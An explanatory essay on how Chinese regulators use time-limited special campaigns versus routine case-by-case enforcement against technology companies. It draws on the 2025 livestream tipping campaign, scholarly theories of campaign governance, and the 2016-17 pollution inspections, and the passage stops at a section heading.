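# Campaigns and routine law enforcement in Chinese technology regulation

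## What a campaign is and what routine enforcement is

In campaign-style governance (*yundongshi zhili*), central leaders choose one priority and mobilize many agencies to pursue it together for a limited time. The method has roots in the Communist Party's revolutionary years. Chinese regulators now use it widely on technology companies through special campaigns (*zhuanxiang xingdong*). An agency announces each special campaign by official notice, with targets, phases and an end date. The alternative is routine enforcement, in which officials apply the law continuously and case by case. They inspect companies, gather evidence, give reasons for any penalty and allow appeals.

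Chinese regulators use both campaigns and routine enforcement. A national statute sets out how an agency may punish a company, and local offices work under it all year. Yet the country's internet regulator also ran more than 60 special campaigns between 2021 and 2025 in a single series, Qinglang ("clear and bright"), which deals with online content and services, according to its director, Zhuang Rongwen (庄荣文, 2026), in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article for the party journal *Qiushi*. He reported that the series removed 828 million illegal or harmful items and led to action against 170 million accounts. He also admitted that many online abuses are stubborn because people make money from them, and that they return easily. He proposed more Qinglang campaigns and more routine governance in response. It remains to explain why officials who have a routine procedure keep turning to campaigns, and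 what each method's achievements and drawbacks are.

### The agencies and the party

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator for online content, data and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video). It is a government agency, but it is also part of the Communist Party's central apparatus, where it is called the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (中央网信办). Zhuang heads the organization under both names and is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. Companies must register public generative AI services with the authorities, a duty known as filing. Zhuang says more than 1,300 services have been filed.

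The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses telecoms and internet services and leads many inspections of mobile apps. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR, 市场监管总局) covers competition, advertising and consumer protection. The police, under the Ministry of Public Security, pursue online crime and lesser offences. They also run campaigns such as "Clean Net 2026", which had covered over 36,000 cyber-related cases by mid-September, according to *China's MPS handles over 36,000 cyber-related cases so far this year* (Du, 2026).

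These fields overlap a good deal. *略谈网络主播的合规监管（上篇）*, by He Jun, Jiang Dongni and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun (何, 姜, 2022), lists eight national bodies with rules on livestreaming, including the tax authority and the culture ministry. Since February 2026, SAMR and the CAC have also shared supervision of livestream sales under joint rules, the *直播电商监督管理办法* (SAMR, 2025).

Most ministries have counterparts in the provinces, cities and counties. A local bureau takes professional direction from the ministry above it, but it usually depends on the local party committee and government for money and senior appointments. The party sets priorities for both ministries and local governments and decides which officials are promoted. Campaign notices follow the party's chain of command. The CAC addressed its 2022 notice on recommendation algorithms to the cyberspace offices of provincial party committees,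 according to DigiChina's translation, *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action* (2022).

### What an agency can impose

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) sets out the penalties an agency may use. They range from a warning or a circulated notice of criticism, through fines and confiscation of illegal gains, to the suspension or loss of a licence and the closure of a business. Detention is the most severe, and only the police and a few other bodies may order it. An agency cannot create a penalty in an ordinary notice, because penalties must be set by a law, a regulation or a formal government rule.

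That list does not include the rectification order, in which an agency tells a company to fix a violation by a deadline. An agency must issue one whenever it imposes a penalty. But it must waive the penalty if the violation is minor, the company corrects it promptly and no harm follows, so rectification often ends the matter. Officials also use measures that the statute does not name. In November 2025 the CAC called in the operators of apps that had failed to label AI-generated content for interviews, ordered them to rectify within a time limit, and had apps removed from stores, according to *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird. For a company that depends on new downloads, a month out of the app stores could easily do more damage than a fine.

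Public naming works in a similar way. The statute treats a circulated notice of criticism as a penalty, and in practice regulators also publish offenders' names to deter others.

### A routine case

A routine enforcement case can be very small. On an October evening in 2025, two culture-market officers in Chongqing's Jiulongpo district spent ten minutes at their office inspecting a local advertising company's website. They clicked on two Japanese cartoons and noted the site's terms for downloading them. The district culture and tourism commission's penalty decision, *行政处罚决定书* (2025), records all this, along with both officers' names and ID numbers and the inspection times to the minute.

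Such precision follows from the Administrative Penalty Law. Under the ordinary procedure a case goes like this:

1. An official finds a lead through an inspection, a complaint or a referral, and the office opens a case. In the CAC's draft of its own procedure, which appears in English in DigiChina's *Provisions on Procedures for Administrative Law Enforcement by Cyberspace Departments* (2022), staff have seven working days to seek the office head's approval, and at least two officers take the case.
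2. The officers gather evidence: documents, electronic data, testimony, expert opinions. They may secure material that could vanish, but must decide within seven days what to do with it. Evidence they obtain illegally does not count.
3. The agency tells the company what penalty it intends, on what facts and on what legal basis, and hears the company's defence. It may not raise the penalty because the company argued back. Before a large fine, the loss of a licence or a closure, the company can demand a hearing, which someone other than the investigator chairs and at which it can cross-examine.
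4. The agency issues a written decision within 90 days of opening the case, unless other rules set a different limit. The document has to contain the facts, the evidence, the legal basis and the routes of appeal.
5. The company can apply for administrative reconsideration, a review inside the government, or sue in court. The penalty normally stays in force while it does so.

An agency that skips the notice or refuses to hear the defence may not issue the penalty. For minor violations, an officer can fine a company up to 3,000 yuan (about $420) on the spot. Anything larger requires the full procedure, which protects companies and takes up officials' time. By default, these cases go to local agencies, at county level or above, in the place where the violation occurred.

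### A special campaign: livestream tipping, October 2025

Many Chinese livestreamers earn their living from tips, which viewers send as virtual gifts they have bought. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Government Launches Campaign to Regulate Livestream Tipping* (2025) linked the government's campaign to several troubling cases that had emerged by the autumn of 2025. In one, a 62-year-old man tipped a streamer 600,000 yuan (about $84,000), partly with borrowed money.

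A campaign begins with a central notice and a target list. On 28 October 2025 the CAC announced a two-month drive against four problems in livestream tipping. Caixin's *China Launches Campaign to Clean Up Livestream Tipping* (2025) lists them as vulgar content meant to draw tips, fake personas, the inducement of minors to tip, and platform features that encourage reckless spending. The targets were as specific as hosts who pose as soldiers or doctors and platforms that let big tippers escape being muted. In the same notice, the CAC told local cyberspace offices to step up enforcement and platforms to standardize their tipping rules, according to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration announced campaign on rectification of abnormal live-streaming tipping practices*.

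Platforms then carry out much of the campaign by inspecting themselves. Jiang (2025), in *China targets vulgar, deceptive livestreaming practices*, described the changes they made in the first weeks. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, issued detailed rules for group livestreams, in which a team of hosts performs together. Kuaishou and Douyu tightened their standards on clothing and dance moves. Tencent upgraded its software for detecting suggestive movements, and a smaller platform, Showself, added a cooling-off period for large or repeated tips.

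The regulator publishes results while the campaign is still running. On 26 November the CAC released model cases, which are real examples that show others what conduct is prohibited. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued ruling banning group-broadcast accounts* lists some of the accounts, including "Heartbeat Girl" and "So Many Cousins", along with their conduct and the resulting bans or suspensions. A week later the CAC reported action against more than 73,000 livestream rooms and 24,000 accounts. Jiang wrote that the campaign had "shut down" all of these. Bird & Bird used the looser "disposed of", which could include temporary suspensions, and added that platforms had published 28 batches of announcements and typical cases. These figures count enforcement actions, not how much abusive tipping remained, on which the CAC offered only its own judgement that conditions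 had notably improved.

A campaign usually ends with a summary of enforcement totals. After a spring 2023 campaign against "self-media", independent accounts that publish news and commentary, the CAC reported 1.4 million deleted posts and 67,000 closed accounts, according to Oman Observer's *China deletes 1.4m social media posts in crack down on 'self-media' accounts*.

Standing rules can follow a campaign. In April 2026 the CAC's party office issued 11 requirements on tipping, summarized in *Livestream tipping services to be regulated* (Jiang, 2026). Platforms must offer spending caps and reminders and refuse tips from children under eight. Children between eight and 16 need a guardian's consent. If a platform mutes an account for a violation, it must also cut off the account's tipping income for two to three times as long.

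On 1 July 2026, the same office opened another two-month campaign, aimed only at group livestreams. Its notice, 中央网信办's *在全国开展为期2个月的网络娱乐团播乱象整治专项行动* (2026), covers six groups of violations. Several had already come up in October, including sexual suggestion, prizes for the biggest tippers, and coaching minors to pose as adults. Others concern evasion, such as teams registering backup accounts to dodge supervision. By late August regulators had penalized more than 7,200 rooms, according to China Daily's *Safety campaign stems improper online activity* (2026). The July campaign had a narrower target, so the gap between this figure and the earlier 73,000 is not evidence of a decline. The launch of a second campaign shows that neither the first one nor the April rules had ended the practices.

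### Overlap, and four tests

Campaigns and routine enforcement are easier to distinguish by definition than in actual cases. An agency cannot create penalties by notice, so a campaign that ends in fines must use those in existing law. When SAMR (市场监管总局, 2026) opened a six-month drive against false advertising of food online, it cited five statutes for its local bureaus to apply, and also asked them for "a batch" of cases, "a batch" of public exposures and "a batch" of new mechanisms. SAMR's advertising campaign of March 2026 had a similar mix. DLA Piper's *China Launches Six Month Enforcement Campaign Targeting Advertising Cautionary Statements* (2026) advised companies that it involved local inspections and sanctions ranging from warnings to fines.

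Politics also affects routine enforcement. In DigiChina's translation of the CAC's draft procedure, assignments from higher-level bodies are an ordinary source of cases, along with complaints and inspections. An officer can follow the usual procedure in such a case while carrying out a higher-level body's priority.

Four tests help to tell the methods apart. All of them are matters of degree.

The simplest test is duration, meaning whether the effort has an end date, as the tipping campaign did. The test is weak on its own, because a campaign can run for a long time or be repeated until it is a permanent part of an agency's calendar. "Clean Net 2026" had already run for most of a year when the police published their figures, and Qinglang returns every year with a new list.

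Campaigns can usually be distinguished from routine enforcement by where the priority comes from. In routine enforcement, a complaint or an inspection points to a particular company. In a campaign, central authorities name a type of conduct, and local officials and platforms look for offenders.

Concentrating resources means that an agency pulls people and attention away from other work. Outsiders can rarely see staffing, so they have to infer it from output. 环球网's *抖音发布2025直播治理白皮书,违规曝光量减少37%* reports that, by Douyin's own count, 18,000 accounts permanently lost livestreaming rights for improperly soliciting tips in all of 2025. The CAC's campaign reached 24,000 accounts across all platforms in about a month. The comparison points to a surge, but it is suggestive at best because the categories differ and Douyin's year includes part of the campaign.

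The procedural test is whether the target received notice, a chance to answer, a written decision and a route of appeal. The tipping campaign looks least like routine enforcement on this test. Some 73,000 rooms in a month is about 2,400 a day, and it is very hard to believe that two officers opened a file on each. Platforms more likely closed most of them under their own user agreements. Bird & Bird describe accounts in another CAC action that autumn as closed "lawfully and contractually". The timetable also supports this explanation, because a two-month campaign is shorter than the 90 days that the law allows for a single penalty decision. A contested case from the first week could lawfully still be open when the campaign ended. Officials also do not always disclose the penalties they impose. In another two-month CAC drive, they did not specify the punishments for three platforms, according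 to The Standard's *China says combating malicious content in two month social media crackdown*.

The tests can also give conflicting results for the same case. In 2025 Fujian's market regulator (福建省市场监管局, 2025) published 13 model cases from work that included a drive against unfair contract terms. In one, a counselling company in Fuzhou sold a 384-session attention-training package for children and refused all refunds after sign-up. The priority came from above and the publicity was typical of a campaign, but the district bureau imposed a 10,000-yuan fine (about $1,400) under named articles of consumer law.

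## Why the Chinese state uses campaigns: the main explanations

The district bureau in Fuzhou could have fined the counselling company under existing consumer law, without a provincial campaign. Scholars disagree about why enforcement so often requires orders from above. Some think local officials lack money or authority, while others think they hide what they know or protect the companies they supervise. Still others think party leaders govern with methods their predecessors learned in the revolution. Economists add that even a regulator with honest staff and no political worries can sometimes do better by concentrating its inspections.

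### A bureaucracy too large to steer by routine

The Stanford sociologist Xueguang Zhou, in *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China*, uses a sorcery scare from 1768 to explain how campaigns begin. A rumour spread through southern China that travelling strangers were stealing people's souls. Local officials correctly judged that the incidents were isolated, but deciding whether to report them was harder. An official who passed on every rumour looked foolish, while one who kept quiet could later be accused of concealment. The Qianlong emperor, who assumed that his officials always played down trouble, decided that they were hiding a rebellion and ordered the whole bureaucracy to find its leaders. Officials then set aside their own judgement and joined the hunt. By November it was clear that no rebellion existed, and the emperor called off the campaign and punished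 some senior officials as scapegoats.

Zhou argues that any Chinese government that tries to run such a large and varied country from the centre faces the same problem. Orders pass through many layers of officials, who know more about local conditions than their superiors do and filter what they report to them. Supervising these officials gets harder as the chain gets longer, and in time the ordinary procedures become slow and officials use them to protect themselves. Leaders then suspend the procedures for a while and use political pressure to push one priority through.

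That pressure works because Chinese officials' careers depend heavily on their superiors' personal judgement. In the bureaucracy that the German sociologist Max Weber described, written rules bind subordinates but also protect them from a superior's whims. Chinese officials have much less of this protection, so they are cautious in ordinary times and act very quickly once a superior's wishes are clear. The party also has committees above the government departments that can make separate agencies work together.

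Zhou names three occasions for a campaign: a crisis that ordinary procedures cannot handle, a crisis that exposes a failure in those procedures, and a policy change that they are unsuited to carry out. He also describes the risks that officials will go too far or use the campaign to settle scores. The emperor complained that if he was strict in a case or two, his officials would "all scurry to be strict".

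China's size and long chain of command, which this account relies on, hardly change from year to year, so they cannot explain why one industry faces a campaign and another does not. The three occasions are also so broad that almost any campaign fits one of them. Zhou's claim that campaigns lose force as they become routine is more testable. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reports evidence against it in pollution control, where repeated waves of central inspections improved compliance even between waves.

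### Methods inherited from the revolution

Zhou's reasoning applies to imperial rule as well as Communist rule. The political scientist Elizabeth Perry, in *From Mass Campaigns to Managed Campaigns*, gives more weight to the Communist Party's history. By the 1940s the party was running campaigns in its wartime bases to raise production and teach villagers to read, and after 1949 Mao Zedong made campaigns a normal way to govern.

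These campaigns followed regular stages. Leaders tried out competing proposals, reduced the task to slogans, circulated a draft to the agencies concerned, and picked model sites. Officials trained at the model sites and then ran the campaign in their home districts. For the most important campaigns, the party pulled officials from their posts and sent them elsewhere in work teams. The teams recruited local enthusiasts and could override local officials who stalled.

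Deng Xiaoping declared the campaign era over in 1978 and told officials to "rely on the masses, but do not launch campaigns". Most scholars believed that engineers and economists had taken over, except in birth control and in emergencies. Perry disagrees, and her main case is the drive to build a "New Socialist Countryside", which the party announced in 2005. The leaders avoided the word "campaign" but took the drive's name and many of its aims from Mao's programme of the 1950s. She calls such efforts managed campaigns, because technocrats adapt revolutionary methods to practical goals. In a later paper, Perry (2024) argues that work teams remain a flexible tool for routine policy as well as for crises.

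Perry's account explains the form of a campaign better than its timing. The model cases that the CAC published during its tipping campaign resemble Mao's model sites. But the hunt for soul-stealers happened more than 150 years before the party existed, so leaders can use campaigns without a revolutionary education. The internet campaigns also lack the crowds of Mao's campaigns, since platforms do most of the work and ordinary users do little beyond filing complaints.

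### More resources, and the authority to use them

*Campaign-Style Enforcement and Regulatory Compliance* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2015) proposes two mechanisms by which a campaign changes the daily work of local offices, which inheritance does not explain. A campaign brings extra resources, and it shifts power between agencies and levels of government. The paper develops this argument from China's efforts to save energy under its plan for 2006 to 2010. It argues that official promises and actual conduct had become "decoupled", and that the campaign brought conduct back in line with promises because local officials now saw failure as a personal risk.

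*Campaign-style enforcement*, a chapter in the book *Reshaping the State*, shows both mechanisms at work in a poor mountain county in the south-west, which it calls County H. The policy was poverty relief, so the case is not direct evidence about regulating companies. In October 2015 the county set up a "Poverty Alleviation Battle Command" under its party secretary. Until then, a deputy county chief for agriculture had nominally been in charge. To punish an uncooperative official, he had to write a report, wait for a party committee that usually met once a month, and then go through the disciplinary body. This gave the official plenty of time to lobby or bribe his way out. The new command included a deputy head of the disciplinary body, who could act directly.

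Money also changed the balance of power. A seconded official from the provincial transport department managed a fund of 22 million yuan (about $3 million) for roads in County H, and county departments that wanted a share had to accept that official's plans. By an unwritten rule, provincial staff who served two years in the county and performed well could also expect promotion when they returned.

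The evidence from the energy campaign has a serious weakness. In a published reply, *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Van Aken (2015) objected that Liu and colleagues had relied on officials' accounts of their own work. Van Aken had taken part in energy audits in Chongqing, which gave none of its districts a failing grade in the five years from 2007, although its own data would have justified at least 17. Van Aken called this "negotiated grading", while officials put it down to poor data and reasonable adjustments for hardship.

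He also argued that Liu and colleagues had neglected the yearly targets on which superiors grade officials. Officials must meet a few "veto" targets whatever happens. "Hard" targets rank next and matter a great deal for careers, followed by ordinary ones. If a change in a target's rank explains the results, the campaign around it may have added rather little. The two effects are difficult to separate because leaders tend to raise a target's rank and launch a campaign together. Dong, Ran and colleagues (2024) at least support the part of the theory about authority. They studied meetings at which central environmental officials called local leaders to account, and argued that a campaign's effect can last beyond the short term if the centre holds real as well as formal authority.

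### Enforcers whom the centre does not trust

In February 2015 China's environment ministry summoned the mayor of Linyi, in Shandong province, after inspectors found major violations at 13 of the city's 15 largest companies. Five days later the city ordered 57 large factories to stop production. At midnight the authorities cut the power to an entire industrial park without warning, and factories that regulators had verified as compliant closed along with the rest. The city also ordered 412 other factories to cut output. Air quality improved during the bans, which ended only when a debt crisis threatened. A senior local official later estimated that 60,000 jobs were lost.

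Denise van der Kamp, in *Clean Air at What Cost?*, calls this "blunt force regulation". Officials apply one crude restriction to every company, use coercion to get immediate results, and don't explain their choice of targets. She found that between 2010 and 2015, officials in 269 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities forced factories to halt or reduce production this way.

Van der Kamp's explanation is a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose work is hard to observe. Central leaders want clean air, while local officials want jobs and tax revenue and may be close to factory owners. She argues that an order to shut plants is enforceable because it is crude. Leaders in Beijing can tell whether plants are shut far more easily than whether a city's inspectors are applying emission standards properly at hundreds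 of them. A shutdown also cleans the air quickly, so leaders can tell whether the city obeyed by checking air quality once afterwards.

She tested this against two rival explanations, that leaders target the most polluted cities or those with too much industrial capacity. *Blunt Force Regulation and Bureaucratic Control* (2023), a chapter of the book, reports that cities where officials had been under-enforcing pollution rules were more likely to face blunt measures than cities with high pollution or overcapacity. Since almost every city faced such measures, the comparison presumably depends on when they were imposed and how severe they were.

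Van der Kamp also rejects the idea that China uses campaigns because its regulators lack resources. Shutdowns continued even though environmental agencies gained staff steadily between 2005 and 2016 and large polluters now have automatic monitors that measure their emissions in real time. But in her own data, blunt measures were more common in places with low revenue per person. When Goron (2023) asked her about this in an interview, van der Kamp accepted that closing factories is easier than monitoring them and that Beijing might know this, though she argued that shutdowns hurt poor areas most, so leaders would be unlikely to order them just to save on inspectors.

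In the same interview, she said a local official had told her that shutdowns help bureaucrats hide past failures, which fits the theory less well. When inspectors catch one factory, someone asks which official let it pollute, but nobody asks this when every factory closes. If this is common, blunt measures force local officials to act but also protect them from blame, and they may well go back to shielding factories afterwards.

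### Long quiet periods and short harsh ones

These accounts concentrate on the campaign itself. Benjamin van Rooij (2016), in *The Campaign Enforcement Style*, looks at the whole cycle. He describes long periods with few inspections, weak penalties and influential companies, followed by short periods in which central authorities watch local enforcers closely and penalties are tough. Politicians control the timing and choose conspicuous targets, sometimes after a scandal. (The legal scholar Angela Zhang has built a similar swing into a model of platform regulation.)

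On this view, the lax period helps explain campaigns, because violations build up until leaders feel they have to act. Van Rooij attributes the pattern partly to China's legal legacy and its authoritarian politics. He adds that Western governments also run campaigns, so campaigns don't require authoritarian rule. Van der Kamp agrees, citing blunt measures in India, the Philippines and Britain, but she thinks authoritarian leaders can sustain such measures longer because they can suppress the backlash.

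The cycle only partly fits internet regulation. More than 60 Qinglang campaigns in five years is about one a month, which leaves the CAC no long quiet period. There may still be quiet periods for a particular kind of conduct, such as livestream tipping, as the CAC's attention moves elsewhere and back.

### What a campaign signals

Local officials always have more targets than they can meet, so they need to know which ones their superiors will actually check. Zhou argues that this is why Chinese campaigns involve "great fanfare". Through slogans, meetings and harsh early penalties, leaders show officials that the usual excuses will not work for now. Political scientists call this political signaling, meaning that leaders act partly to change what others believe about their priorities. The signal is more believable when it involves a sacrifice, because a leader who did not think a problem was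 important would be unlikely to sacrifice 60,000 jobs over it, while any ministry can call a problem important in a document.

Factory owners and platform managers who have relied on friendly local officials learn from a campaign that those officials can no longer protect them. Because a campaign targets a whole type of conduct, a company can also see that it is at risk before any inspector visits. For the public, a campaign such as the tipping drive is evidence that leaders have noticed a scandal.

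Companies and officials usually learn less from a published fine than from a campaign. The fine concerns one company's past conduct, and a local office may have taken three months to decide it. Competitors learn that the conduct is illegal and roughly how large a fine it might bring, but not whether anyone plans to inspect them. When a district bureau fines a company 10,000 yuan, officials in the next province have no reason to change their plans. But a very large fine from a national regulator can work much as a campaign does.

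On the other hand, campaigns are often poor at showing where the legal limit lies, which a careful reader can learn from a written penalty decision. Van der Kamp interviewed a factory owner in southern China who had survived a crackdown on waste recycling. Officials were urging the remaining factories to move into a "cleaner" industrial park. He refused because he did not trust the government to treat the move as clean enough. He understood that the government was serious, but he did not know what he could do to be safe. The owner of one such park later told Van der Kamp that it had only the most basic infrastructure.

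### The arithmetic of a crackdown

A campaign can also make sense without any distrust or politics. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, start from the standard economic account of deterrence. Applied to a company, it holds that the firm complies if

*p* × *F* ≥ *g*

where *p* is the chance that the regulator detects a violation, *F* is the fine, and *g* is what the firm gains by violating the rule. The product *p* × *F* is the expected fine.

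Take 1,000 firms that would each gain 15,000 yuan (about $2,100) from a violation, with a fine of 100,000 yuan. The regulator can inspect 100 firms, and an inspection always reveals a violation. The result depends on how it uses those 100 inspections:

| Strategy | Chance of inspection | Expected fine (yuan) | Firms that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 10% | 10,000 | None |
| Concentrated on 500 firms | 20% for those firms, 0% for the rest | 20,000 or 0 | 500 |
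| Concentrated on 666 firms | Just over 15% for those firms, 0% for the rest | Just over 15,000 or 0 | 666 |
| Spread evenly, with the fine doubled | 10% | 20,000 | All 1,000 |

If the regulator spreads inspections evenly, every firm's chance of being inspected is slightly too low to make it comply. Concentrating inspections on half the firms gets that half to comply with no extra staff. A 15 percent chance of inspection is enough, so the regulator can extend the campaign to two-thirds of the firms. But doubling the fine or increasing the number of inspectors by half, to 150, would work better than any campaign. In this example, the case for a campaign depends on the regulator being unable to do either.

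Concentrating inspectors can also reduce compliance. Suppose half the firms gain only 5,000 yuan from a violation and the other half gain 30,000. With inspectors spread evenly and the original fine, the 500 low-gain firms comply. If the regulator moves every inspector to a random half of the market, only the low-gain firms in that half comply, about 250 in all. Eeckhout and colleagues show that the best strategy is either to treat everyone alike or to divide people into two groups and watch one more closely. Using two groups works best when many potential offenders have gains just above what an even spread can deter. Treating everyone alike works best when most have small gains and progressively fewer have large ones.

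The theory has been tested on speeding in Belgium, where the police announced some radar checks in advance. On one motorway near Ghent, an announcement raised a driver's chance of passing a working radar from under 1 percent to about 20 percent. Speeding fell by between 5 and 15.5 percent, depending on the statistical model. The theory predicts a fall, but this one is small for such a large rise in risk. Drivers did not slow down on other roads at the same time, so the deterrent effect was limited to the roads where checks were announced.

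### What the arithmetic leaves out

Eeckhout and colleagues assume that people cannot move from the watched group to the unwatched one. Chinese campaigns often make such a move easy because the notice gives an end date. A livestream host who behaves for two months and then returns to old habits has still complied for as long as the model predicts. A factory that postpones dirty production until the inspectors leave is a bigger problem because it may pollute just as much over the year.

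Offenders also learn how to evade inspections. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomized trial in Chile that sent inspectors to vendors who were selling fish illegally, then used mystery shoppers to see how the vendors responded. Predictable visits and very frequent visits worked less well because vendors found ways around the checks. An uncertain schedule should therefore help. In an earlier version of their paper on repeated inspections, Shen, Wang and Zhang (2023) argue that firms stay careful between waves of inspections because they expect another but do not know when it will come.

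The formula's third omission, which matters more in China, is that a detected violation may not lead to a fine. Agencies must waive the penalty for some minor violations, and local officials may protect an important taxpayer. Let *q* be the chance that a detected violation ends in a fine. The expected fine is then *p* × *q* × *F*. If *q* is one-half, the doubled fine of 200,000 yuan gives an expected fine of 10,000 yuan, and every firm in the first example goes back to violating. If central supervision raised *q* to one, every firm would comply again without more inspections.

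Deterrence also requires that law-abiding firms be better off than violators. The Linyi shutdown removed that difference, since compliant factories closed too. A manager who expects the same treatment next time has little reason to buy filters. *Reflections on China's campaign-style environmental governance and the way forward* (2019) reports that Chinese legal scholars have discussed "white lists" of firms with good records as a remedy. Officials can promise listed firms exemption from the next campaign, so the threat of a campaign gives firms a reason to accept stricter rules in advance.

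### Where the explanations compete and where they fit

Liu and colleagues' explanation and van der Kamp's imply different policies for Beijing. If local offices mainly lack resources, as Liu and colleagues argue, permanent staff and budgets should make campaigns rarer. If local officials protect companies, as van der Kamp argues, a better-funded office may just protect them more effectively. In pollution control the evidence favours van der Kamp's explanation, because shutdowns continued while staff and monitoring grew. Resources still matter, though, because low revenue is linked to blunt measures. Liu and colleagues' other mechanism, the shift of authority, is compatible with van der Kamp's argument, since moving power upwards is an obvious response to distrust of local officials.

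Zhou and Perry disagree less than they seem to, because Zhou explains why leaders use campaigns when ordinary procedures fail, while Perry explains why Chinese campaigns involve model cases and temporary teams. Zhou's account does conflict with that of Shen and colleagues on the effect of repeating campaigns. If Zhou is right, officials and companies will gradually stop taking frequent campaigns seriously. Shen and colleagues suggest that they will take them more seriously, provided that another wave is always likely.

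Under the extended formula, several of the accounts can be true at once. Extra inspectors raise the chance of detection, and shifting authority to the centre raises the chance that detection leads to a penalty. Signaling changes what companies believe about both chances, and companies that know a campaign's end date know when those chances will fall again.

In internet regulation, the unreliable agent is the platform rather than the county government. The CAC can deal directly with a few large platforms, so it depends less on county offices than the environment ministry does. But a platform that takes a cut of every tip has a reason to overlook abusive tipping, much as a county has a reason to overlook a factory that pays it taxes. After two months, the CAC can count closed livestream rooms, as Beijing can count closed factories, but it would be far harder to check whether the platform had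 judged each room correctly.

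## Pollution inspections, 2016 to 2017: a test of whether compliance lasts

China's central environmental inspections of 2016 and 2017 are a better test of whether compliance lasts than any internet campaign, although they targeted power plants and factories. Instruments record air pollution every hour, including after the inspectors leave. It is very hard to tell how much abusive tipping returns after a campaign, because no instrument measures it.

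In 2013 the environment ministry began putting automatic monitors on the smokestacks of about 30,000 heavily polluting plants, which together produced more than 75 percent of China's industrial emissions. The monitors measure dust, nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide, and each plant's hourly readings must appear on a provincial government website in real time. According to Shen and colleagues, outside contractors install the equipment, cameras film it around the clock, and officials check it on site at least once a month to prevent tampering. A plant could still turn off its monitor when emissions rose, but cities' own air monitors give researchers a second set of readings.

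### How the inspections worked

In January 2013, fine-particle pollution in Beijing reached nearly 22 times the World Health Organization's daily guideline. In mid-2015, a central reform commission approved a plan to inspect how local leaders were enforcing environmental law. A pilot team went to Hebei, the province that surrounds Beijing, in early 2016. Teams then inspected the other provinces in four batches of seven or eight, and by September 2017 they had spent about a month in each of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions.

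*Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that serving or recently retired leaders of provincial or ministerial rank headed the teams. Their rank mattered because the inspections targeted local party committees and governments as much as companies. *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) describes the procedure. A province learned the details at most six weeks before the team arrived. The team then opened telephone hotlines, mailboxes and social media channels for complaints, and made unannounced visits to companies. City environmental bureaus had to check each complaint while the team watched. A company with a confirmed violation might have to close, clean up or pay a fine. After the visit, the team reported its findings to the provincial government, which had to submit a rectification plan to the central government and publish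 it.

The hotlines exposed companies that local officials had protected for years. One was Laoganma, which makes a popular chilli sauce and is a major taxpayer in Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province. Its neighbours had long complained of greasy fumes. To attract the company, the local government had taken over the company's duty to control pollution, paid for the work, and signed a contract that restricted visits from the environmental bureau. When the central team reached Guizhou in April 2017, it received 19 complaints about the fumes in three days. The team interviewed the company four times that year, and city and provincial officials then held their own interviews and set a deadline. Shen and colleagues write that Laoganma reportedly solved the problem by adopting new technology and moving a factory.

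According to official totals for the whole round, the teams received about 135,000 complaints, and authorities punished about 29,000 companies, imposed fines of 1.43 billion yuan (about $224 million) and detained 1,527 people. They also held 18,199 officials accountable, 875 of whom ranked at least as high as a county's top leaders. The fines averaged roughly 49,000 yuan per punished company, a very small sum for a large power plant. The inspections probably got more of their force from the threat to officials' careers than from the fines.

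### Separating the inspections from everything else

These totals, like the CAC's, count enforcement and not results. Comparing pollution before and after an inspection would not be enough either, because sulfur dioxide was already falling across China as emission standards became stricter, and it also varies with the weather and the season. Researchers therefore often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one:

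effect = (inspected cities after − inspected cities before) − (other cities after − other cities before)

Suppose sulfur dioxide falls from 50 to 30 micrograms per cubic metre in inspected cities and from 50 to 45 in cities not yet inspected. The estimated effect of the inspections is the difference between the two declines, 20 minus 5, which is 15 micrograms per cubic metre, or 30 percent of the starting level.

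This is right only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without the inspections. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the trends were parallel beforehand. Karplus and Wu also argue that the timing had little to do with pollution, since Beijing meant to inspect every province and chose each batch partly for regional variety. They gave more weight to comparison plants that resembled the inspected ones in traits such as age, ownership, local income and past pollution.

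The inspections came in waves, which can also bias comparisons between cities. If a newly inspected city is compared with one inspected six months earlier, where pollution is rebounding, the new inspection will seem more effective than it was. Researchers can avoid this problem by using only cities not yet inspected for comparison, but none were left after September 2017. The method is therefore much more reliable for estimating an inspection's effect on air quality in the month it takes place than two years later.

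### What happened at the coal plants

Karplus and Wu's 2020 paper covered 973 coal power plants in 89 cities. The final version, published in 2023, has revised estimates. During the month-long inspections, sulfur dioxide at coal plants in the targeted cities was on average 25 to 52 percent lower than in cities that no team had yet visited. After the scrutiny ended, an average of 54 to 62 percent of that reduction disappeared. At a plant where sulfur dioxide had fallen by 40 percent, this would have left it 15 to 18 percent below its starting level.

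The likely explanation is that managers switched on scrubbers they already owned while the inspectors were in the province and used them less after the inspectors left. A scrubber removes sulfur dioxide from a plant's exhaust, and about 80 percent of the plants in the 2020 paper had one before the inspectors arrived. Managers could easily go back to their old practice because they had not spent money on new equipment. Running a scrubber takes labour and energy, and one estimate puts the cost at a quarter of a generator's profit margin. The gas is invisible, and an inspector cannot easily tell when a plant has stopped its scrubber.

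Pollution returned faster at state-owned plants that answer to the central government, which had sent the inspectors, than at those that answer to a city or a lower authority. Earlier research had described how city bureaus struggle with central state-owned companies, which outrank them. A city bureau could rely on the central team's authority during an inspection, but had to deal with the company alone afterwards. The slower rebound at locally owned plants may only reflect lower electricity output, so it does not prove that they had become cleaner.

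Karplus and Wu find it odd that the ministry could watch the pollution return, since it had access to readings from automatic monitors. They suggest that Beijing may have hesitated to constantly override local governments, or that the inspections were partly meant to gather information and shift public blame onto local officials. If shifting blame was the purpose, the inspections could succeed politically without a lasting fall in pollution.

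### Evidence that some of the improvement lasted

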